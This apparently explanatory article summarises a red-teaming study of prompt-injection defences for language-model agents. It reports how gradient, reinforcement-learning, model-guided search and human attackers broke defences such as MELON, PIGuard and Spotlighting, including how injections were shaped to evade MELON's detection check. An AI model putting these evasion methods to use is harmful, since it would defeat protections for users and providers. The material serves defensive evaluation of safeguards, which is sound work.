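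The defences fall into four groups. Some add protective text to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate filter to detect attacks, and some rely on a secret, such as a test hidden from the attacker.

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: white-box, "black-box with logits" (gray-box in the terms used here), and black-box with replies only.

They chose the attack they considered most promising for each defence and didn't run every attack at every level. The table shows what the attacker read from the target while building each attack.

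| Attack | Signals used | Defences tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search with gradients (GCG) | Gradients and loss | 1 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies and the probability of the wanted output | 4 | 98–100% on two jailbreak defences, and every case tested on a third defence |
| Search guided by a language model | Replies and tool use, plus the filter's score where there was a filter | 8 | 71–99% |
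| People | The agent's reasoning and tool use | 8 | Every scenario |

Success is measured differently for Data Sentinel, the fourth defence in the reinforcement-learning row, because the attacker had to make the model perform another task, such as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

In the search attack, one language model proposed new injections after seeing the results of earlier ones, and another rated each result from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. The table gives its success rates against Gemini 2.5 Pro with seven defences and against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. The lowest rate was 71%, against a filter called PIGuard, which also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

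GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

A fixed injection template, which uses no feedback from the target, succeeded in 30% of cases on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and in none on GPT-5 Mini. The search raised these rates to 100% and 75%. Reading the replies clearly helped, but the search also had hundreds of attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback.

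One test comes closer to measuring the value of prior knowledge. A defence called MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. With no information about this check, the search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B. With a full description of MELON, it produced injections that took effect only in the first run, and success rose to 95%.

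### What 100% means for human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

In that comparison, people had many more independent starts than the search, which ran once per scenario while up to several hundred people tried each one. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

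In the MELON scenario, only 1.1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. A service may therefore be fairly safe from one careless attacker but will probably fail against hundreds of determined ones.

Submission rates are also a poor way to compare defences. In one scenario, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the Spotlighting defence, compared with 28.8% without it. The defence may have made the model more vulnerable, but the difference could also come from who took part and how often they submitted. Participants could repeat a successful attack in a shorter form, and the competition rewarded brevity.

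### What withholding gradients or scores can achieve

A defence that only withholds gradients would have stopped only one of these four attacks. The human attackers and the language-model search never used gradients, and together they broke eight of the defences on most or all of the cases tested. By the nesting argument, an attacker who also had these systems' weights could do at least as well.

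Withholding token probabilities is unlikely to be enough either. The search used replies and tool use, and it succeeded in at least 95% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the defences that only add text to the prompt. Restrictions such as Google's on its fine-tuning service can remove one source of information and make an attack harder, but the attacker can still learn from replies.

It is unclear how much more computing power is needed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on it. They wanted to know only whether an attack was possible. They argue that a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. A provider may still value a day's delay if it can detect the attack in that time.

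A query limit would have to be strict. When the search succeeded on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 13 queries. On GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON, the median was 110. Both figures exclude failed searches.

The study also doesn't measure how much each signal helps an attacker. That would require running the same attack on the same defence with the same budget, once with the signal and once without it. The closest comparison is on RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt. The gradient attack had a 96% success rate against RPO and the reinforcement learning attack had 98%, but the two attacks differ in method as well as signal.

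Reinforcement learning used the target's probabilities against all four defences, so those results don't show how well it would work with replies alone. Other attackers have learned from replies alone, though some that started from scratch against strongly defended models never succeeded. The search used the filters' confidence scores, which a provider could hide. Competition participants got past the same filters without being told that any defence was in place.

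None of the four attacks submitted embeddings, so the results don't show how well these defences would work against a soft prefix. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection couldn't have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These defences limit what the text can influence, whatever the attacker knows about the model, but they suit only tasks the agent can plan in advance.
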